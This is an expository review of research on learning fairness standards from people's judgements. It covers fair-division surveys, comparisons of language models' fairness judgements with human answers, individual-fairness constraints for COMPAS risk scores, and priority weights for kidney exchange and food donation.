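The clearest finding in the first version is the drop from 77% to 13% just below the maximin share. Participants were probably not calculating maximin shares, which requires comparing many ways of dividing ten goods. The shares in the lower group were also worth less, by about 10% of the total on average, so a threshold of roughly a quarter would produce the same drop. One participant was satisfied "as long as I received more than 25% of the total".

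Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that people perceive their shares as fairer when they can see everyone else's, but the evidence for this is weak. Overall acceptance rose from 69% to 81%, but only the first version included deliberately small shares. For the three kinds of share that appeared in both versions, combined acceptance rose from 80% to 86%. Acceptance of maximin shares fell slightly, and none of the three kinds showed a significant change. There is better evidence that showing other people's values lowers acceptance. The two versions that asked whether a share was acceptable used the same kinds of shares, and acceptance fell from 81% to 65%.

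### Why the two questions give different answers

The wording of the question had the largest effect. When participants could see all the shares, they found 73% of them acceptable, but chose to keep only 31% when offered a swap. Envy-free shares did significantly better than proportional ones only under the swap question.

A person can accept a share and still want a better one, just as an employee can consider a salary fair and still take a higher one. The "acceptable?" question is about whether a share is good enough, while the swap question is about whether a better one is available. Participants' answers fit this reading. The share's fraction of the total value was generally among the best predictors of their answers to the "acceptable?" question, and how much they could gain by swapping was the best predictor of their answers to the swap question.

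This makes the success of envy-freeness under the swap question close to circular. A share is envy-free if its owner would gain nothing by swapping, so people who want the most valuable bundle will keep an envy-free share whatever they think about fairness. Most participants did want the most valuable bundle. When they didn't know the others' values, they took 85% of the swaps that would have benefited them.

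The swap answers also contain many errors. In an envy-free allocation, no swap can make either pirate better off. Yet participants who could see the other pirates' values asked to swap in 35% of these cases, compared with 8% for participants who couldn't. Those who saw the values had several numbers to compare for each share and may have mistaken another pirate's valuation for their own. People also generally rated the versions showing these values as harder. The fall from 92% to 65% for envy-free shares therefore probably reflects confusion more than a change in values.

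Neither question is about whether the whole allocation is fair. Several participants pointed this out, including one who found their own share acceptable but added that "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew!" Hosseini also distinguishes what is fair for me from what is fair for all. A designer who wants to avoid complaints could reasonably ask recipients whether their shares are acceptable, and one who expects people to trade could ask about swaps. To learn a fairness constraint for everyone, the designer would need to show people whole allocations, as the survey about advertisements did.

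### The same questions put to language models

Han and colleagues gave the pirate questions to language models. For each human participant, they ran every model once through the same ten questions in the same order, producing about 1,500 answers per model. The seven models in their main results included small open ones, such as Phi-4-14B, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent.

The models' answers matched the corresponding person's between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4 matched most often, and the models with the most advanced reasoning did no better than smaller ones. These rates are low. People accepted or kept 55.5% of all the shares, so a program that always answered "yes" or "no swap" would have matched them about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did.

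Perfect agreement with the human responses wasn't possible, because people disagreed with each other. On a subset of the questions, a program that always gave the most common human answer would have matched 81% of the responses. That figure is probably too high to expect when predicting new people's answers, since only about four people answered each question and their own answers helped decide which was most common.

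The models drew a sharper line than people did between strict and relaxed standards. These are the percentages of shares that people and four of the models accepted or kept, across all versions:

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Proportional up to one good | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 48 | 46 | 39 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97 | 64 | 21 | 19 | 22 |
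| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96 | 48 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |

GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share and almost none that met only a relaxed standard. DeepSeek-70B's average acceptance rates in this table are much closer to people's, but it often differed from them on which shares to accept. Its answers matched individual people's only 63% of the time, and it rejected 30% of the shares worth at least half the treasure, which people nearly always accepted.

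The wording of the question also affected the models. Phi-4 judged 63% of shares acceptable but kept only 26% when asked about swapping, a drop similar to people's. GPT-5.6-Terra's figures were 30% and 26%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues also tried wordings that people hadn't seen. Acceptance fell when they replaced "acceptable" with "fair", and when they asked about the "allocation" instead of the "share".

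Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, and Han and colleagues used another language model to classify it. When a model was shown only its own share, its reasoning was mostly about whether the share was worth a quarter of the total. When it could swap and the allocation wasn't envy-free, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain. This supports the view that the two questions measure different things, though written reasoning may not show what determined an answer.

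Every model took at least 80% of the swaps that would have benefited both pirates, or at least harmed neither, compared with 47.5% for people. Hosseini and colleagues counted only swaps that strictly benefited both, and people took 54% of those. Most models never gave up value to help another pirate, while people did so in 17% of the cases where they could.

Han and colleagues interpret the 17% as consistent with concern for others. But it amounts to seven swaps, in the version where people often chose swaps that helped nobody. Confusion could explain some of the apparent generosity and some of the missed opportunities for mutual gain. The models may therefore differ from people partly because they make fewer mistakes with the numbers.

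Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, didn't solve the problem. Han and colleagues trained two of the models on 1,190 answers and tested them on questions that weren't in the training data. Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 46% to 73%, but on questions that showed all the shares, it now gave the most common answer, "acceptable", every time. Gemma-3-27B's overall agreement fell from 56% to 50%, and its agreement on the swap questions fell by 40 points or more. Han and colleagues conclude that the existing human data are too limited for this purpose, but they don't rule out fine-tuning in general.

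### Asking models to divide the goods

In the pirate questions, each model was one of the recipients. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) instead asked models to divide goods "fairly" among other people. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, on tens of thousands of problems.

They scored each allocation on total value, as a share of the maximum possible, and on how close it came to envy-freeness up to one good. The second score is 1 if the allocation meets that standard. It is 0.5 if someone's share is worth only half as much to them as another person's, even after the most helpful removal of one good. For comparison, they used an algorithm that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities:

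| | Total value, % of maximum | Envy-freeness up to one good, average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94 | 0.17 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 86 | 1.00 |

The models tended to give goods to whoever valued them most. If one person values everything twice as highly as another, this approach gives that person everything. The models' envy scores fell quickly as people's total valuations grew further apart, while total value stayed high. The results changed little whether the prompt described objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for corporate teams.

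Cookson and colleagues see this as evidence of what the models prioritise when asked to be fair. The models may instead have chosen the allocation that was easiest to compute. Their instructions were to return only the allocation, without any reasoning. Finding the highest number for each good is simple, while avoiding envy requires comparing whole bundles.

A further test suggests that ability isn't the full explanation. When the prompt defined envy-freeness up to one good and asked for it by name, the scores improved but still fell as valuations diverged. When it presented the same requirement as a mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed stable, while Claude continued to favour total value. The word "fair" and the setting seem to have brought in other considerations, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini. A designer who has chosen a standard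 should therefore state it as mathematics or use an existing algorithm that guarantees it.

In one study, most models acting as recipients rejected shares that met only a relaxed standard of fairness. In the other, models acting as planners often produced allocations that failed even the relaxed standard. The models differ between the studies, so the role may not be the only cause. Still, we should not assume that a model has one view of fairness that any question will reveal.

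### Models as substitute judges

Language models are an appealing substitute for people because they can label thousands of allocations cheaply. They would also be a separate source of judgements, unlike PreferenceNet's scorer, which trains on its own labels.

These results weigh against relying on a language model for these judgements. The models agreed with people best on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with each other and a simple rule would do. They did worst on shares that met only a relaxed standard of fairness. A designer most needs judgements about these shares, because an exactly fair allocation often doesn't exist. A designer who relied on GPT-5.6-Terra would conclude that hardly any of these compromises are acceptable, although people accept nearly half of them.

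A stricter judge has drawbacks, even though it may seem safer. Han and colleagues point out that a model negotiating on someone's behalf could reject an allocation that the person would have accepted. If many organisations used similar models, those models might all reject the same allocations.

Replacing people with a single consistent model would also remove disagreement from the data. If half of recipients accept a share and half reject it, the model's answers would show either full acceptance or full rejection. A designer could still use models to find allocations worth showing to people, but would need to compare model and human answers separately for easy and contested cases, because a high overall agreement rate could come almost entirely from the easy ones.

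### Learning who picks first

Restricting what a network can learn is another way to limit the harm from mistaken judgements. PreferenceNet rewards fair allocations but doesn't guarantee them. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network*, designed a network that learns from example allocations and always produces an allocation that is envy-free up to one good, even if it learns badly.

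It relies on round-robin, in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining good. If Ann picks before Ben, she never envies him, because in every round she chooses while his pick is still available. Ben may envy Ann, but without her first good, he is effectively picking before her in every round, so his envy disappears. This argument works for any picking order, so the network can choose the order without breaking the guarantee.

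The picking order can matter a lot. If the order is Ann, Ben, Cara, and Ann breaks her tie in favour of the painting, the result is the allocation at the start of this section, worth 16, 8 and 11. If the order is reversed, Cara gets the painting and the clock (23), Ben gets the rug (8) and Ann gets the lamp (6). An expert who habitually favours certain people may be following an unstated order, which the network is trained to recover from examples.

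A small change in the network usually leaves the order and the picks the same, so training gets no indication of which changes help. During training, Maruo and colleagues therefore replace the strict order with an approximate one and let people take fractions of goods. A person takes a fraction of each remaining good proportional to exp(v/τ), where v is the good's value and τ is a "temperature". If Cara can choose any of the four goods, she takes 73% of the painting and 27% of the clock at a temperature of 1, and over 99.9% of the painting at 0.1. After training, the network uses strict orders and whole picks, so the guarantee is exact.

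Maruo and colleagues tested the network only on synthetic data. They generated 100 training examples with 15 people and 5 goods, or 30 people and 10 goods. The examples followed a rule that gives each good to whoever values it most, which stood in for an expert's unstated judgement. The network came closer to this rule than round-robin with a fixed order did. It also beat an earlier network that had only a penalty for envy and whose allocations were almost never envy-free up to one good.

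The test couldn't show how well the method would reproduce an expert's sense of fairness, because the rule used to produce the examples ignores fairness. Each person valued all the goods almost equally, but some people valued everything more than others did. The rule therefore tended to give all 5 goods to one of the 15 people, while envy-freeness up to one good allows each person at most one. Even a perfect learner would have matched the examples on only about one good in five.

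The guarantee also excludes some good allocations. No picking order produces the envy-free division among Ann, Ben and Cara, in which Ben gets the lamp and clock. With four goods, only the person who picks first gets two, and if Ben picked first, he would take the painting.

The value of the guarantee depends on what people think of the standard. When the pirates could see all the shares, they found acceptable about 60% of the allocations that were envy-free up to one good, but they would have kept only about one in six.

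## Constraints for defendant scoring learned from pairs of people

A court that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending can give any number of them a low score, so it isn't dividing a limited resource. It can still be unfair if it gives very different scores to two people with similar records. To learn which differences people object to, researchers show them two individuals and ask whether a fair system would treat both alike. The answers can replace the measure of distance between people that individual fairness requires.

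### From answers to constraints

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use the answers directly, without working out a distance. For each pair, A and B, a person picks one of four options: A and B must get the same outcome, A must do at least as well as B, B must do at least as well as A, or the two may differ freely. A distance can't express the one-sided options, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

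Jung and colleagues cite the tennis player James Blake, who wrote, after an umpire penalised Serena Williams at the 2018 US Open, that he had said worse and not been penalised. In effect, he was saying that Williams should be treated at least as well as he was. His complaint compares two people and leaves open whether either deserved a penalty. They also illustrate the distinction with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

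The answers then restrict what a computer program may learn. Let P(x) be the probability that the program gives person x the favourable outcome. The program must make as few errors as possible, subject to two limits. Whenever someone has said that y must do at least as well as x,

P(x) − P(y) ≤ γ + α(x, y),

and over all the pairs shown to the panel,

average of w(x, y) × α(x, y) ≤ η.

The designer chooses γ, the gap tolerated for any pair, and η, the average excess over γ tolerated overall. The excess for a particular pair is α(x, y), which can't be negative, and w(x, y) is the share of the panel who made the demand about that pair. An answer that two people must get the same outcome counts as a demand in each direction. The limit η is a hard constraint, unlike PreferenceNet's reward for fairness.

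Suppose Williams has a 50% chance of avoiding a penalty, Blake 80% and John McEnroe 90%. Half the panel wants Williams to do at least as well as Blake, and 70% want her to do at least as well as McEnroe. If γ is 0, the excesses are 0.3 and 0.4. Weighted by those shares of the panel, they add up to 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.43, and averaging over the six ordered pairs of players gives 0.072. The umpire would therefore break a limit of η = 0.07 but satisfy one of 0.08.

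The training works like a game between two players. One proposes a program that makes few errors, and the other penalizes it for the pairs on which it breaks the limits. The penalties rise while the violations persist, and the result is a random mixture of the programs from every round. Jung and colleagues prove that this mixture is nearly as accurate as the limits allow and nearly satisfies them. The proof assumes that the learner can solve an ordinary classification problem perfectly in each round, but real learners use approximations.

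They also prove that fairness carries over, on average, to pairs that nobody has judged. If the people and pairs are sampled randomly and the samples are large enough, the average excess in the whole population will be close to the average in the data. An individual pair could still fare badly, and the guarantee covers only the views of the same panel. The theorem also requires impractically large samples. For a model of modest flexibility (a "VC dimension" of 10), it requires more than six billion defendants and over 100 million pairs to ensure that the two averages differ by less than 0.1. Much smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

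### What 43 students asked for

Jung and colleagues tried the method on records of 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the records to examine COMPAS, a tool that helps American judges make bail decisions by predicting who will reoffend. Of these defendants, 46% were arrested again within two years.

Each of 43 undergraduates judged 50 random pairs of defendants. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. The students received no guidance about fairness and said only whether the program should treat the two defendants equally, so the study didn't use the one-sided options. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 per student. The researchers then trained a separate program on each student's constraints.

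With no constraints, the program was wrong 32% of the time. With the strictest constraints, the error rate reached 50% for some students. The learner seems to have missed some better solutions, because a program that predicts that nobody will reoffend treats every pair equally and is wrong only 46% of the time.

Between these extremes, the amount of error added by the fairness constraints varied widely from student to student. For some, error rose almost in a straight line as the permitted gap shrank. This is the worst possible trade-off, because any designer can achieve it by using the best program for some decisions and tossing a coin for the rest. Tossing a coin for half the decisions halves every gap and raises the error rate from 32% to 41%. For other students, the program removed most of the unfairness with only a slight increase in error.

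Students who asked for more constraints generally got less accurate programs. At a permitted gap of 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the error rate was 0.69. But among students with about 16 constraints each, error rates still differed by almost 8 percentage points. The correlation with error was weaker, at 0.49, for the number of constraints that pair a defendant who reoffended with one who didn't, even though treating such a pair equally guarantees a mistake. It is unclear what else made some students' constraints harder to satisfy.

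Jung and colleagues also treated all the students as one panel and let the program determine which constraints to violate. It could match the accuracy of the unconstrained program while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. But the program will violate the constraints that reduce accuracy most, and those may be the ones people care about most.

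Programs that satisfied the students' answers more closely tended to have more similar false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and equal false positive rates are a standard definition of group fairness. The relationship was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. All these results come from the records that the researchers used for training, and the students were not people whom COMPAS affects.

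### What people mean by "unfair"

Two members of the team worked on a follow-up study with people closer to the decisions. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. Participants compared pairs of invented child abuse reports and said which child, if either, the program should give higher priority.

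All 12 participants agreed on only one of 14 pairs, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. At least ten agreed on five pairs. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority. With so few participants, these counts are rough, but they suggest that a panel's constraints will often conflict.

In the interviews, some participants also called a decision unfair because they thought the program had made a mistake about one of the children, regardless of what it had predicted for the other. A web survey would have hidden this reason. If a designer recorded the complaint as a demand for equal treatment, the program could satisfy it by making mistakes about both children. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants struggled when two cases differed in many ways at once, as random pairs of defendants usually do.

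### Fitting a distance to people's judgements

A constraint on one pair says nothing directly about the next defendant. A distance does, because it applies to any two people whose records are available. The usual choice is a Mahalanobis distance, which in its simplest form gives each characteristic a weight:

d² = (weight for age) × (difference in age)² + (weight for prior offences) × (difference in prior offences)² + …

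Suppose the weight is 0.01 for age and 0.04 for prior offences. Two defendants who differ by eight years and three offences have d² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so their distance is 1. The full version also allows characteristics to interact. A computer can adjust the weights until the distances match people's judgements.

Using these weights requires a strong assumption about how people judge similarity. The difference between zero and three prior offences counts the same as the difference between 20 and 23, though many people would regard a first offence as more significant. Jung and colleagues avoid such assumptions and don't require their respondents to be consistent.

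Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, fitted such distances to judgements of 200 Broward County defendants. Their 20 respondents, who all reported having served on a jury, rated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, from 1 to 5, instead of comparing defendants. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar people. Ratings are often easier to obtain than comparisons, but this method assumes that a risk rating reveals a person's view of fairness.

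The learned distances were significantly better than an unweighted distance at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's. They were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of the five nearest defendants. Wang and colleagues also ran a test with COMPAS scores in place of the human ratings. They describe the improvement in that test as large, but the best learned distance reduced the error rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points, from between 31% and 40%.

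Their own data also cast doubt on the assumption, because respondents who gave the same risk rating often disagreed about whether to grant bail. Among the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one respondent would have granted bail to 76.5% and others to none.

A more direct approach is to ask people about similarity itself. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use questions such as "is A more similar to B or to C?" and allow for mistaken answers. They prove that their method finds the true distance if that distance has the Mahalanobis form and there is enough data. In simulations, programs that were fair under the learned distance were almost equally fair under the true one. However, the answers were also simulated, and one test with 120 imaginary people used half of all possible questions,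 or about 840,000 answers.

These comparisons also don't determine the size of the distances. If every distance doubled, B would still be closer to A than C is. The model uses people's mistakes to estimate the size, inferring larger distances when answers are more consistent. A careful panel could therefore permit larger differences in treatment than a careless panel with the same opinions. Christina Ilvento's method, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), adds a few questions that ask for the distance as a number, but Olson and colleagues point out that people may find these hard to answer.

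Other critics doubt that there is a true distance to find. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the similarity of two people as "essentially contested", meaning that people can reasonably understand it in different ways, and expects any practical measure to fall short. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, adds that human judges may share biases. Deciding which characteristics are relevant also requires a moral judgement about fairness, so that judgement must come before the distance. These are good reasons not to treat a fitted distance as a definition of fairness, but it could still be a useful summary of one panel's views, which others can inspect and dispute.

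### How large a gap is acceptable?

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asks separately which people are similar and how far apart their scores may be. The study again used the Broward County records. Ten annotators judged whether the defendants in each pair were "similarly situated", for 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles omitted race, but the heading named the population.

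Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.549 for one population and 0.512 for the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of all answers were "similar", these values would mean that two annotators agree on about 77% and 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority answer for each pair, scaled so that people at a distance of 1 or less count as similar.

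Another 60 people then judged 200 pairs each, making 12,000 judgements. Thirty Black respondents judged pairs of Black defendants, and 30 white respondents judged pairs of white defendants. For each pair, they saw both defendants' profiles and risk scores and said whether the difference between the scores was acceptable. They were told that the earlier study had confirmed that the two defendants were similar. In fact, the pairs had been chosen using the fitted distance, so respondents who thought two defendants were quite different could express this only by accepting a larger difference in scores.

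For each respondent, Shah estimated the gap at which they would accept half the pairs. The median was 0.039 for the Black respondents and 0.063 for the white respondents, or about 4 and 6 percentage points of risk, so people wanted similar defendants to have very similar scores. About half of each panel had a stricter limit than the median, so a program that uses the full allowance will often produce gaps that those people would reject.

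The difference between the panels is not well established. A test on these estimates gave a p-value of 0.05, but an alternative way of estimating each person's limit gave 0.14. Under that alternative, the interval for the difference in medians included zero (−0.035 to 0.075). Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the two panels judged different defendants. Each panel would have to judge both populations to separate the panel's effect from the defendants'.

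### Meeting the limits without changing the decisions

Shah next trained programs to keep the scores of similar defendants within chosen limits. The table shows how often they broke the limits of 0.039 and 0.063. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a defendant's score and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The last three rows are for the first row's scores shrunk towards one half.

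| Program | Similar pairs over the limit, % | Accuracy, % | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to a limit of 0.10 for both populations | 22.1 | 68.1 | 0.211 |
| Trained to 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4 | 67.2 | 0.218 |
| Trained to 0.039 for both | 1.9 | 66.6 | 0.222 |
| Scores shrunk to half their distance from 0.5 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 0.224 |
| Scores shrunk to a quarter | 0.4 | 68.1 | 0.236 |
| Scores shrunk to a tenth | 0 | 68.1 | 0.244 |

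Training to the respondents' limits cut violations from 22.1% to 3.4% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The first program already had a looser fairness limit, so this isn't the full loss of accuracy from adding one. The programs used COMPAS scores in place of sex and the severity of the charge, which the annotators' study had used. Some pairs that counted as similar in training might not have been similar under the distance fitted to people's answers. The results show how much accuracy is lost by meeting a numerical limit of this size, but they are weaker evidence that the program respects what the respondents wanted.

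Shrinking every score to a tenth of its original distance from one half left no violations in the sampled pairs and did not reduce accuracy. This appears to be an even better result, but it would not change the decisions of a court that detains anyone above 0.5. Suppose two similar defendants score 0.55 and 0.45. The gap of 0.10 breaks the limit. After shrinking, the scores are 0.505 and 0.495, which easily satisfies the limit, but the court still detains the first defendant and releases the second.

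The Brier score reveals the problem, but accuracy doesn't, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, and the shrunken scores improve on that by only about a sixth as much as the original program's scores did. A defendant with a 90% risk now scores 0.54, which would badly mislead a judge who read it as a 54% risk. Shah therefore recommends reporting measures like the Brier score alongside compliance.

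The trick would be less attractive under the rule that Jung and colleagues use, because it limits gaps in the probability of the decision itself. Shrinking those probabilities towards one half would make the decisions nearly coin tosses, with an obvious loss of accuracy. When a fixed cutoff turns scores into decisions, a designer who wants similar people to get similar decisions should check the decisions as well as the scores.

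Other forms of empty compliance don't depend on shrinking. Fleisher imagines a college that rejects every applicant and a risk tool whose makers raise everyone's score by the same amount. In both cases, similar people still get similar treatment, but all of them can reasonably complain. Shah notes that limits that apply only within each population would also allow everyone in one population to score 0 and everyone in the other to score 1. Respondents who only compare defendants from the same population can't object to this, no matter how unfair they would find it.

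### Changing scores as little as possible

Moving the existing scores only as far as necessary meets a new limit with smaller changes. Suppose two similar defendants score 0 and 0.4 under a standard that allows a gap of 0.4, and a new panel allows only 0.1. Moving both scores inwards by 0.15 gives 0.15 and 0.25. Any other adjustment that meets the limit would move at least one score by more than 0.15. Shrinking both towards one half until the gap is 0.1, for example, would give 0.375 and 0.475, which moves the first defendant's score by 0.375. If the limit instead rose from 0.1 to 0.4, scores that met the old limit would not need to move.

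Repairs require larger changes to scores when an old standard remains in force alongside a new one. Shah gives an example with four people who score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an old standard that lets neighbours differ by at most 1/3. A new standard lowers this limit to 1/6 for the first two people and for the last two. Moving each score by 1/12 would satisfy the new standard, but it would leave the second and third people 1/2 apart, which breaks the old one. To satisfy both, some scores have to move by 1/6, twice as far. In longer chains, this multiple can reach half the number of people, so a panel that tightens the limit on a few pairs may force large changes in the scores of people it was not asked about.

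## Kidney and food priorities learned from pairwise choices

A kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another, whereas a court can lower one defendant's risk score without raising anyone else's. Researchers have tried to learn people's priorities by asking them which of two patients should get a kidney, and which of two charities should get a food donation.

Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. Kidney exchanges let these patient–donor pairs swap, so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. A swap typically involves no more than four pairs, because all the operations must happen at the same time so that no donor can back out. Most exchanges find swaps by computer and give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange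 Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive the weights from the public's judgements instead.

### Which attributes should count

They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. They set aside attributes that the US system already uses, such as medical compatibility. These were the most common of the rest:

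| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the first three. The counts partly depend on what respondents happened to think of. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably increased its count, and more people might have approved of using criminal records if the survey had asked about them directly.

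This step is still valuable, because comparisons alone don't let people say that an attribute should be irrelevant. If a survey shows each patient's race, some answers may depend on it, and a program trained on those answers will learn to use it. Most participants did not find race acceptable to consider, so Freedman and colleagues left it out of the later questions, though they acknowledge that subtler biases could remain.

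### Eight patients and their weights

They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair, which produced 8,092 choices, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into weights:

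| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Chosen, % | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 76.8 | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | about 63 | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1 | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 43.5 | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36.3 | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 23.6 | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6.4 | 0.003 |

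Each weight is the exponential of the patient's strength, so the model implies that 70% of people would choose the second patient in the table over the third (0.236/(0.236 + 0.103)).

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, in which each unfavourable attribute multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. The published results for this model seem to contain an error. They give a weight of 0.291 to the young, healthy drinker and 0.132 to the young patient who has cancer and rarely drinks. A young drinker with cancer should then have a weight of 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038, but the paper gives 0.089. All eight values fit if the factors are instead 0.291 for cancer, 0.132 for drinking and 0.089 for being 70. These factors produce the same ranking as the table above, so the two models probably agree on the order. The simulations used the weights in the table, so the error doesn't affect them.

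### Breaking a tie

The adapted program first finds the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney, ignoring the weights. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight among those that reach this number.

Suppose Maria has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Tom and Ruth both have type B and donors with type A. Maria's pair can swap with Tom's or with Ruth's, but not with both, so two patients get a kidney either way. Tom is 30, rarely drinks and has skin cancer in remission. Ruth is 70, rarely drinks and has no other major health problem. Maria's weight counts in both totals, so the program chooses Tom because his weight of 0.236 is higher than Ruth's 0.070.

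If a different set of swaps could help three patients, the program would choose it even if each patient's weight were only 0.003. Freedman and colleagues restricted the weights this way because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes, for example two patients of one kind with three of another.

Survey respondents didn't compare two patients with two others either, yet the program adds up weights to break such ties. If it can save either the highest- and lowest-ranked patients in the table (total weight 1.003) or two patients of the second-ranked kind (0.472), it picks the first option. But the weights reflect how reliably people choose a patient, and Freedman and colleagues warn that a weight four times as large doesn't make saving that patient four times as important. They therefore also tried weights in the same order but evenly spaced from 1 down to 0.993. The totals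 are then 1.993 and 1.998, so the program picks the second option. In simulations, the two sets of weights gave very similar results, so such reversals seem to be rare or to cancel out.

### Who gains and who loses

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the weights. About 62% of pairs found a match in both cases. The rate was about the same for every kind of patient without the weights, but with them the highest-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked.

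Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The other pairs matched at similar, high rates under both programs, whatever their weight.

Using the weights only to break ties limits the harm of a mistaken judgement. If the public is wrong to rank heavy drinkers so low, the mistake can change who gets a kidney, but it can't reduce the number of patients matched that day. By contrast, PreferenceNet adds its learned score directly to revenue, so an error in the score can change any part of the allocation.

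The patients who lose can still be severely harmed, because the exchange runs repeatedly and a 70-year-old drinker with type O blood may lose one tie after another. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they think should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### A separate model for each stakeholder

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study of food donations, did involve the people concerned. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a charity for each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations.

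The 23 participants were three of the organisation's staff, eight people from recipient charities, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. They took part over a year, and 15 completed every individual session. Lee and colleagues explain that none of the charities' clients took part because they knew little about how the service worked and the organisation had no contact details for them, so charity staff spoke for them.

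Each question described two charities and asked which should receive a donation. The descriptions gave the travel time, the number of clients, how poor the area was, its access to fresh food, and how recently and how often the charity had received donations. One charity might be 10 minutes away in a fairly wealthy area, while the other was 40 minutes away in a poor area and had received no donations for three months. Participants answered 40 to 50 random questions while thinking aloud, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. A program then fitted a model to each person's answers, with one weight for each factor.

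Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who chose between their own rule and the learned model, ten preferred the learned model. For the 14 people with results for both, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, and their own rules predicted 78%. Individual results varied widely, however. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56% of the time and the written rule 80%.

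One charity worker kept his written rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow principles, and he distrusted his own case-by-case choices. A staff member found that the comparisons made her think about daily problems such as travel time, while writing a rule led her to favour poorer areas. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. The same person can therefore express different views in comparisons and in written rules, and a designer can't assume that the comparisons show the truer one.

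### Majorities that go in a circle

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the available charities, and the program combines the rankings. It can't simply follow the majority on each pair, because majorities can be inconsistent even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people's models rank four charities from best to worst:

- Voter 1: A, B, D, C
- Voter 2: B, D, C, A
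- Voter 3: C, A, B, D

Two of the three prefer charity A to charity B, two prefer B to charity C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever of these charities gets the food, a majority would rather give it to another.

Lee and colleagues use the Borda rule, which gives points for position. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place none:

| Charity | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
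|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

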